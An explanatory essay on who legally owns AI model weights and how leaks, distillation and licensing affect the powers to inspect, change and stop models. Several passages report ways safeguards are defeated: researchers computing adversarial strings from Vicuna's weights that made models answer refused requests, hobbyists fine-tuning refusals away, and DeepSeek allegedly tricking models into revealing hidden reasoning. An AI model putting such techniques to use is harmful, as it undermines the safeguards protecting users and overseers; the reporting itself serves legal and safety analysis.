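# Who Owns an AI Model's Weights, and What Ownership Does to Oversight and Shutdown

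## What model weights are and what it means to own them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Together, the weights and the program determine how the model responds to what a user types. No one writes the weights by hand. According to a committee of the California Assembly, the developer breaks text, pictures or sound into small units called tokens, the network predicts the next token, and software measures the error and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the next prediction slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the adjusting ends, and the resulting numbers are the weights.

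Meta's Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) calculates that at ordinary precision, which takes two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. A connection that carries one gigabit a second copies the file's 1,120 gigabits in about 19 minutes. Storing each weight at lower precision, in half a byte, shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes and the copying time to under five minutes. Training, by contrast, can occupy a great many expensive computers for months. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, the copy works as well as the original, and the original stays where it was.

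Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, starting from the learned weights instead of from scratch. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, give an example that matters for safety. A developer may train a model to avoid reproducing copyrighted material, and once the weights are public, someone else may fine-tune that restraint away. Developers who want to prevent this keep the weights private and let others use the model only through a service (a closed-weight model). Others publish the weights for anyone to download, with or without license conditions (an open-weight model).

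In either case, a developer's ownership rights are less settled than the sums involved suggest. The United States has no special property right in AI systems, so lawyers have to work out which older kind of right fits each part of a model. These rights fit the weights, the most valuable part, least well.

### Copyright

As of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights, and such a copyright is unlikely, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide. Copyright is how the law protects ordinary software, and it would be the most useful right to have in weights, because it binds people who never signed a contract and covers altered versions as well as exact copies.

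One difficulty is that US copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court left that rule standing in 2026 when it declined to hear the case of a computer scientist who had named an AI as the sole author of an artwork (Kilgour, 2026, *The Founders' Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI*). The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a patron who tells a commissioned artist what to depict but leaves the execution to the artist. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) applies the comparison to training. A developer chooses the data and the method, but no one at the company decides that a particular number in the third layer should be 0.1 rather than 0.2, and the final values depend heavily on chance.

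Weights are also hard to copyright because they are functional. The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and a weight does nothing except take part in a calculation. A Lawfare commentary on free speech contrasts source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which serve only as instructions for a machine. The same contrast applies to copyright. Under a similar rule in European law, a form dictated by technical function is not original. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post of January 2024, treats this as the hardest obstacle.

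The developer's best argument for copyright starts with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Like weights, object code is numerical, unreadable to people and made to operate a machine, yet US courts treat copying it as infringement. If object code can qualify, a weights file can't be ruled out just because it consists of unreadable numbers. As for authorship, a team picks the data, designs the network, decides which behavior to reward and keeps going until the model has the character the team wanted. The Supreme Court accepted photographs as works of authorship in 1884 because of the photographer's choices about pose, costume and light, even though a photographer does not place each grain of silver on the film.

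Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code. A compiler translates source code into object code, and the law protects the programmer's original work in that translation. Weights have no human-written original. Duan's theory of software copyright, in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (2026), would widen the difference between code and weights. Duan would base protection on the parts of a program that are meant for human readers and don't affect the computer's operation, such as comments, spacing and certain variable names. Duan is writing about code, but a weights file contains almost nothing of that kind.

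The case against copyright looks stronger, mostly on authorship, though the photograph comparison is decent and a sympathetic court could accept it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* objects that even if a model could count as a computer program, copyright would not protect its most valuable feature. That matters less than it seems, because people who take weights generally copy the whole file, number for number. A court would only need to recognize a thin right against exact copying to cover such cases.

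Developers have indirect ways to claim or protect the weights, but none is promising. Franceschelli (2024) describes training as a form of compression and the weights as compressed data, which suggests that a developer might claim the weights as a store of its training material. But developers mostly do not own that material, and copyright holders already make the same argument against them. The small program that runs the weights is probably protected by copyright, but that helps developers very little because other programs can load the same weights.

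Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 could help a developer claim copyright in a model's weights. It says the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". If weights counted as a literary work, a developer would fit that description well. But the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives developers little reason to rely on the section. It notes that the section requires originality, a test tied to human personality, for works that by definition have no human author. It also notes that there is hardly any evidence of anyone using the section, and that the government proposes to remove it.

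A court in China has gone further than any of this commentary, protecting a model's structure and parameters under unfair competition law rather than copyright. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that redraws a user's face as a comic-book character. That August a rival, Yiruike, added a very similar effect to its B612 app. SLW's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, a post by a US patent law firm, reports that the court compared the two models and found their architecture and the numbers in their layers highly identical, and that Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences. On March 31, 2025 the court held that Yiruike had used Douyin's structure and parameters without permission. It based liability on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which forbids conduct against business ethics. SLW's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases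 Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the Supreme People's Court then put the case on its list of model decisions for 2025. The court reasoned that Douyin had paid for artists' drawings and computing power, while Yiruike had avoided that expense. The ruling protects a developer against a competitor, but it is far less clear whether it would reach a hobbyist or a researcher who competes with nobody.

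### The European database right

The European Union's database right, which has no counterpart in the United States, rewards investment without requiring creativity. Directive 96/9 gives the maker of a database 15 years of control over the extraction and reuse of its contents, and a substantial new investment restarts the term.

Model weights do not fit easily under the EU's Database Directive. The directive covers collections of independent materials that a user can retrieve one by one, but a single weight means nothing outside its network. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in a dispute over horse-racing lists, that only money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts toward protection, not money spent on creating it. Money spent on training would seem not to count, because training creates the weights.

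The January 2024 post from Wolters Kluwer argues the opposite. It points out that the court has since taken a broader view and accepted a topographical map as a database, because material has value if some third party finds it valuable. It also suggests that training could be described as the costly structuring of information that already existed in the data. The point about databases is plausible, but the description of training is strained, and the post itself calls the requirement hard to satisfy. Even if the argument succeeded, only makers based in the EU could claim the right, which excludes most of the companies whose weights are likely targets for theft.

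### Trade secrets and contracts

The remaining option is to own weights as a trade secret, which in US law can be almost any technical or business information. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, says the information must be actually secret, not generally known or readily ascertainable by people who could profit from it, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* says closed weights pass this test "comfortably". Lerner and Passamaneck (2024), in *Untangling The Legal Complexities Of Trade Secrets And AI*, point out that the statute does not require a human creator, so the lack of one doesn't rule out protection as it does under copyright. Courts have thrown out other AI companies' claims for describing the secret only as "artificial intelligence" or "machine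 learning", but a claim over weights can avoid this problem by identifying a specific file.

Most of the work in protecting a trade secret is taking reasonable measures to keep it secret. A California jury weighs, among other things, whether the company restricted access to people with a business need, whether those people signed confidentiality agreements, and whether the company neglected other reasonable measures. For AI, Chambers adds encryption, tiered access and monitoring for attempts to extract the model. A trade secret claim fails without reasonable measures. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a woman accused OpenAI of taking her methods for developing AI. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reports that the court dismissed her trade secret claim because she had not alleged any measures to keep the methods secret and had developed them in conversation with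 ChatGPT.

An owner can lose a trade secret by publishing the weights or by being careless with them. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up this protection for that file at once. An owner can also lose the secret if other people arrive at the same information honestly. The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery and espionage as improper means of getting a secret, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation.

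In 2023, a speaker quoted by Rutgers asked a panel of trade secret specialists whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and the speaker recalls that several of them laughed. OpenAI later accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. LawAI, a legal research group, objects to calling this theft because the person distilling the model still cannot see inside it. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) concludes that legality depends largely on how the person got access to the model and what contract or statute limited that access.

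Developers therefore rely heavily on contracts. They can use them to require secrecy from employees, customers and cloud companies, forbid distillation, ban certain uses or reserve a right to end someone's access. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley explain that US courts usually enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but often refuse to enforce terms that were only posted on a website. People regularly re-upload open-weight models with the license altered or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms. Whether those terms would hold even against someone who did agree is a separate dispute. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence. That seems too pessimistic for weights that their owner has kept secret, but about right for all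 others.

### Owner, holder and user

Owning a model's weights means having legal rights over them against other people, while possessing them means having a working copy. A holder is anyone who possesses the weights, even if they obtained them illegally. Holders include thieves, cloud companies that store the weights for a developer, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model. For most practical purposes possession matters more than ownership, because a holder can run the model immediately, while the owner's lawsuit may take years.

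Access is weaker than either. Most people reach a model through an API, a connection that sends their requests to someone else's computers, where the weights stay, and returns the answers. The company providing the API can filter requests and answers, add its own instructions to the user's, or close the account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which changes how the model behaves for them without giving them the changed weights. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann place hosted services at the end of a scale where developers keep the most control, and released weights at the end where they keep the least.

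Export controls can apply in any of these categories, because they regulate transfers regardless of who owns the item or whether the owner consents. A government lists certain goods, software and technology and requires official permission, called a license, before anyone sends them to particular countries or people. Sending a file over the internet counts as a transfer, just as shipping a box does. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, with exceptions such as permanent residents. This is called a deemed export. An American company might therefore need a license before letting a foreign engineer in its California office open a controlled file. A customer using a model through an API ordinarily receives answers and not the technology itself, so a rule about transferring weights does not automatically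 cover that customer.

### The powers to inspect, change and stop

People who want to make a model safe, or check that it is, need to be able to inspect it, change it and stop it. Each of these abilities depends on a different part of ownership.

Inspecting a model means examining its weights and its internal activity as it runs. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to reading only the model's answers. The owner has the right to keep others out, so while the weights are secret, outsiders can inspect them only if the owner agrees or a court or statute requires it. Even a company that says its trade secrets were stolen faces this barrier. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges that departing engineers took its source code and that one of them then went to OpenAI. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* observes that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen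 code contributed to a model's abilities without deep access to the defendant's systems, including the weights.

Changing a model means altering its weights, usually by fine-tuning, or altering the safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring. Legally, this depends on the right to control modified versions, which copyright would provide if it applied and which a license can grant or withhold. In practice, anyone who possesses a copy of the weights can fine-tune it without permission, whether the change improves the model or makes it worse. If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw in its own copy, the fix does not change any other copy.

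Stopping a model means ending its operation and keeping it ended. For a closed model, this depends on the right to withdraw the service and on whatever rights the owner has to recover or destroy stray copies. Stopping is by far the most fragile of the powers because it needs the cooperation of everyone who holds the weights, and a single copy on a portable drive is enough to defeat it. Inspection needs only one willing holder.

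### Property that acts

Much of this is true of any valuable file. A film, for example, is also expensive to make and takes minutes to copy. Unlike a film, a model connected to other software can send messages, write and run programs, and make purchases without a person approving each step.

The law normally governs people and companies directly, since a court can order them to stop and punish them for refusing. A model is not a legal person. Even when it can act, it is legally something that people own, license, lose and steal. Chambers finds that US intellectual property law has no separate category for AI agents. When an agent copies protected material, the legal analysis is the same as if the operator had copied it by other means, and an agent that ignores a notice or gets around an access restriction may weaken its operator's position in court. The nearest old comparison is the law of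 dangerous animals, which holds the keeper liable for the harm an animal does, but a model, unlike an animal, can be copied in 19 minutes. A rule that a model must not help anyone build a weapon is in effect an instruction to every holder of that model to train it, filter it or switch it off, and it works only as well as the state's ability to find those holders and make them obey.

People who worry about AI safety draw opposite conclusions from this. One camp favors exclusive ownership. They argue that if a single company has the only copies, regulators and courts know which company to contact or order to act, and a safeguard or shutdown applies everywhere at once. Trade secret law also helps, because the encryption and restricted access that preserve the legal right also protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights gives up this control, and no later law can restore it.

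Critics of exclusive ownership reply that a single owner is accountable only if somebody can check what it reports, and that exclusive ownership lets the company decide who checks. The secrecy that protects weights from theft also keeps researchers from examining them. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers' terms of use discourage good-faith research as well. xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement of a 2024 California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The court refused a preliminary injunction, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). The law covers data, not weights, so the refusal shows only that an appeal to secrecy does not always succeed.

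The two camps are partly arguing about different powers. The case for exclusive ownership is strongest on changing and stopping a model, and the case against it is strongest on inspection. In principle, a law could let one company keep the only copies and still require it to admit inspectors bound to confidentiality, since the weights would remain secret. The harder disagreement is over whether governments would pass such a law and enforce it against the companies with the most capable models, and whether a government that could order those companies to stop would use that power well.

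## The 2023 LLaMA leak and what an owner can do after weights are copied

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. On March 3, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server for a court to shut down.

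A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program, written from scratch, that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Meta could not use any copyright it had in its own code against people who used Gerganov's.

Meta's first legal step was to send a copyright notice to GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. In the notice, dated March 20, Meta (2023) claimed that a project called llama-dl, and most or all of the copies other users had made of it, infringed its copyright in LLaMA. US law lets a copyright owner send such a notice without going to court, and a site that promptly removes the material avoids liability. GitHub acted against 403 repositories. However, llama-dl was a short script for downloading the weights from elsewhere and did not contain them, so the takedown made the weights a little harder to find but left every existing copy in place.

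On March 31 the script's developer filed a counter-notice, stating a good-faith belief that the material infringed nobody's copyright. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner has started legal action. GitHub restored the script, and Meta appears to have taken the matter no further, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. No judge ruled on whether LLaMA's weights were protected by copyright. Meta may have let the matter go because suing over a script would have risked a ruling against its already doubtful copyright in the weights.

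In June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed the risks before the release and what it had done since the leak. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The letter had no legal force. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download, for business as well as research.

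Nobody has reported recovering a copy of the original LLaMA, and it is hard to see what recovery would have meant once other people were building on it. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $600. Another academic team made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The team at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to a copy of LLaMA. This formally complied with Meta's license, but the differences worked just as well with a leaked copy. By May a hobbyist was publishing LLaMA-based models fine-tuned on data from which he had removed the refusals.

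### Leaks through customers and suppliers

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed it behaved much like the private models of Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. A watermark can help trace a leak to its source, but it doesn't stop the file from running. Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the uploader consider giving Mistral credit, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Users later converted the compressed file back into a form easier to fine-tune and merged it with other models.

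Meta and Mistral had chosen to hand out the weights that leaked, whereas the owners in the Fireworks case had only rented computers. Fireworks AI runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers, so it holds many weights that belong to others. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first public notice, three days later, reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day, they used that provider to get into Fireworks' own development machines and ran their own workload there, according to the company statement in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

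On November 9, Fireworks corrected its description of the early October breach, saying it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). An "incomplete" model could be one saved partway through training, which may run well, or a file with pieces missing, which may be useless. 杨 describes the attack as LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it while the victim pays the bill, so the weights were probably not the target.

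Fireworks revoked credentials, isolated the affected systems and suspended some self-service uploads and downloads. These steps protect the remaining files but don't affect copies already taken. A customer that owned a model it had trained at Fireworks had to rely on Fireworks to discover the theft, and part of Fireworks' security depended on a supplier many customers had probably never heard of.

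### Which powers survive

After a leak, the owner can still inspect the model, and so can anyone else who has a copy. Once LLaMA and its descendants were in circulation, researchers could study their internal activity without asking Meta. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, one of those descendants, to calculate odd-looking strings that made the model answer requests it would normally refuse. The same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The finding was useful both to safety researchers and to anyone who wanted to misuse a closed model.

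Once a model's weights are copied, each holder can change only their own copy. If Mistral had found a dangerous flaw in Miqu in February 2024, it could have published a corrected version and hoped that people would choose it.

Once weights are copied, the owner loses most of its power to stop the model. It keeps some leverage over businesses, because a company that can be identified and sued may not want to build a product on stolen weights, and cloud providers and websites can refuse to host them. Hardware also limits who can use a leaked model. A compressed copy of the largest LLaMA fits on a well-equipped personal computer, but a much larger model may need a rack of specialized chips, and governments can find people with a rack of chips more easily than people with a laptop. None of this would stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, the holders that governments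 worry about most.

### Copying abilities through the front door

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still train its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

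Much of the evidence concerns how the requests arrived. The agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, and a gray market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. They say that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and that DeepSeek tricked models into writing out the reasoning that their developers keep hidden. That reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows a student model how to reach an answer.

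Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published some of this in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company says it used information attached to the requests to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

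None of the six companies answered reporters' requests for comment when the advisory came out. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to its own technology and did not address the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In July, after similar accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, the commerce ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* calls that the Chinese government's first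 direct response to the Kimi K3 accusation.

The ministry has a point that distillation is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary development methods with unauthorized data collection, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

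There seems to be good evidence of large-scale querying, though the request logs belong to American companies that compete with the accused. The evidence that Beijing knew is weaker. The agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy and say it was used to train DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Most of the American models the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are newer. Distilling them could have improved later updates to V3 and R1, but not the original versions that made DeepSeek famous. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough, and a campaign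 that began in late 2024 had very little time to affect V3.

Distillation on this scale also involves too little data to be where the models got most of their general knowledge. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a few billion tokens is well under a thousandth of that. Distillation could still matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason through problems or use software tools, because those stages need far less data. In an April memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House made the same accusation of industrial-scale copying, but even it doubted that the copied abilities hold up.

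One of the agencies' recommendations could make outside oversight harder. They advise developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, but to inform safety researchers and other evaluators of any such change. A researcher the developer doesn't recognize who sends thousands of similar test questions looks a lot like a distiller, and so could unknowingly publish measurements of a deliberately weakened model.

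### Whether trade secret law reaches distillation

Distillation produces a student model with different weights and leaves the teacher's weights secret, so a developer that sues over it cannot claim that its weights were taken. The developer would have to claim that the secret is what its model has learned, and that collecting enough of the model's answers amounts to taking that secret by improper means.

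The obvious defense to a claim over distillation is reverse engineering, which US trade secret law permits. A customer pays for access, studies how the product behaves and builds a competitor. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer writing for Mondaq, counters with *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision in which the defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a quote for free, but the court held that taking them at a scale no person could manage might still be improper. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

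IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices* argues instead that a trade secret claim would probably fail, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and copied software code, and distillation involves neither. legallayer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* answers that the reverse engineering defense protects people who own a product outright, whereas an API customer has only a conditional license. The federal statute also counts breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage as improper means, and legallayer argues that these categories already cover distillation campaigns.

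A duty of secrecy is hard to establish, because developers generally let customers publish the answers they get. A ban on training a rival model on those answers doesn't require customers to keep them secret. Fake accounts and disguised locations are better evidence of impropriety, but the developer still has to show that the answers it sold contained a secret. Contract claims look more promising, as do claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, if the distiller lied about its identity or got around access controls.

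No court has settled the question. Rutgers describes a lawsuit filed in February 2025 as a test of whether extracting data from a generative AI is misappropriation. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that in June 2026 Tishler still told the *New York Times* that the legality of distillation was "not clear". A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

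Even winning in court might not end the use of the student model. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, and a business that downloads a model may not know where its abilities came from. Under the federal statute, liability depends on whether that business knew or had reason to know of the wrongdoing, and Tishler considers it uncertain how this rule applies to a file on Hugging Face. The original developer can close the accounts it catches and improve the safeguards on its own model, but it cannot change or withdraw the student model.

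### Whether ownership makes weights safer

Supporters of exclusive ownership argue that the rule on reasonable measures encourages security, and it does give companies an incentive. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* notes that many recent trade secret awards have exceeded $100 million, and a company that neglects its security may lose the chance to win one.

But "reasonable" is a modest standard. In the classic American case, from 1970, a photographer flew over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant to discover a secret process. The court ruled for DuPont and refused to fault the company for not putting a roof over the construction site, because the expense would have been out of proportion. It is sensible not to make the owners of chemical plants spend enormous sums on defense. But the same rule can make heavy security less necessary for the owner of model weights, even though the public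 may need it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by which attackers a developer could probably keep out. The first level stops amateurs, and the second stops professional hackers making a modest effort. The third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, the fourth most operations by leading state intelligence services, and the fifth those services' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level at the time without government help. A developer with confidentiality agreements, restricted access and ordinary corporate security might satisfy a court while reaching only the second level.

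Leading developers have since set stricter security goals. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls, intended mainly to stop sophisticated attackers other than states. That goal is close to RAND's third security level. Anthropic said the standard was not meant to defeat the most capable states. One of the controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Copying Llama 3 70B takes 19 minutes at one gigabit a second, but would take about 13 days at a thousandth of that speed, which gives security staff time to notice.

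Companies that host other people's models may be further behind. In 2026 a financially motivated criminal group, the kind of attacker that RAND's third level is meant to stop, got into Fireworks. RAND also recommended keeping weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, but companies have commercial reasons to put them on more. Mistral gave Miqu to customers to start working with them, and Fireworks' customers put their weights on its machines to use its service.

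None of these levels does much about distillation, because the model's answers are meant to reach users. Just Security argues that companies' technical defenses against it have not been enough and that the government should step in. The case for protecting weights from theft with more than reasonable measures must also rest on something other than trade secret law, which compensates an owner for lost business. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have no trade secret claim, and the owner need not have considered the hospital when deciding how much to spend on security.

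## Meta's Llama license and the enforcement of conditions on downloadable weights

After the 2023 leak, Meta largely gave up on keeping Llama's weights private and instead tried to control what people did with them. Llama 2's license included a list of banned uses, and Meta kept such a list in its licenses through Llama 4 in April 2025. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open-weight models, Meta cited the list as one of its precautions.

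A company with a closed model can enforce its rules by closing accounts. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a political group that used OpenAI's model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips in conversations with voters. OpenAI banned the developer's account. Meta has no such account to close once someone downloads a Llama model, and according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it cannot see what they type into the model or what comes out unless they publish the material or send it to Meta. Meta therefore depends mostly on other people to notice violations, which they can report to an email address it provides.

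### What Llama users agree to

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. They may then copy, modify and share the model for free, but they must follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which bans military use, espionage, weapon development, malicious code and the operation of critical infrastructure. They may not remove safety measures or switch on functions that Meta has disabled, and they must tell their users about any known dangers of what they build.

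Some of these bans are broad. In an example from Meta's FAQ, an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's power grid, although it may use it for unrelated work. Meta considers exceptions case by case.

The ban on removing safety measures also covers people trying to make models safer. A researcher who removes Llama's refusals in order to measure how easily it can be done is breaking the policy. Henderson and Lemley object that Meta has no exception for good-faith research. Meta's FAQ invites researchers to write in for permission. Anyone can inspect Llama's weights, but a researcher who wants to follow the rules needs the owner's consent to run one of the most useful safety tests.

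The license also restricts very large companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users across all their products in the month before Llama 4 came out, the company must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse for any reason. When the clause first appeared in Llama 2, Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. The clause gives Meta some say over the deployments that would reach the most people, but it selects companies by size, not by how careful they are. A company that passes 700 million users after the release date does not need a separate license.

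If a user breaks any term, Meta may end the license, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. The license gives Meta no right to audit the user's computers, demand proof of deletion, or end the license of someone who has followed the rules. If Meta discovered an unforeseen danger in Llama 4, it could ask everyone to stop using the model, but the license would not oblige them to. The license ends automatically only if a user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property, in which case it ends on the day of filing. A user who breaks the terms in some other way, such as by building a weapon, keeps the license until Meta finds out and ends it.

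### Responsible-use licenses and permissive ones

Some other developers use Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which also allow free access but ban certain uses. The best known came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It bans uses such as giving medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans on the next user. Henderson and Lemley doubt that all such bans are wise, since a general ban on medical diagnosis could do harm if many developers adopted it.

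The Stable Diffusion license gives the developer broader rights to change and stop a model than Llama's does. The developer reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But Stable Diffusion is a file that runs offline, so the developer has no way to restrict or update a downloaded copy.

DeepSeek started with a license of this kind and then dropped it. The original V3, released in December 2024, came with a list of banned uses, including any military use. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a short software license that allows almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice. It moved V3 to the same license in March 2025. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that also covers patents. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025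 under the MIT license with an added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. None of these permissive licenses bans harmful uses or lets the developer end the license because of them.

Meta has since moved the same way, releasing Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licenses. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day criticizing US restrictions that benefit foreign labs, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Competition from permissively licensed Chinese models probably explains much of the change.

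European law gives developers another reason to simplify their license terms. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, models do not qualify for this exemption if their licenses include limits based on the number of users.

Some open-weight models still carry restrictive terms. Cooley told clients in August 2026 that open-weight licenses were increasingly customized. Meta has also kept the old terms for its old models. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Meta edited the Llama 3 license three days after releasing Muse Glimmer but changed only some web addresses.

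### Whether Meta has anything to license

A license is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Someone who ignores the conditions on ordinary open-source software is copying it without permission, so its author can sue for infringement. Henderson and Lemley argue that this remedy doesn't work for weights. If copyright does not cover weights, as seems likely, people who copy Llama never needed Meta's permission, and Meta can't enforce its conditions by threatening to withdraw it. Meta licenses whatever "intellectual property or other rights" it has in the model, without specifying which rights those are.

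Even if Meta had a copyright, it might not be able to use it to enforce the safety terms. In US law, breaking a condition of a copyright license can be infringement, but breaking a separate promise is only a breach of contract. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that World of Warcraft players who used bots against the game's rules had only broken a promise, because the rule had too little to do with the rights that copyright gives an owner. A ban on military use has the same weakness, since an army that runs Llama makes no more copies of it than a call center does.

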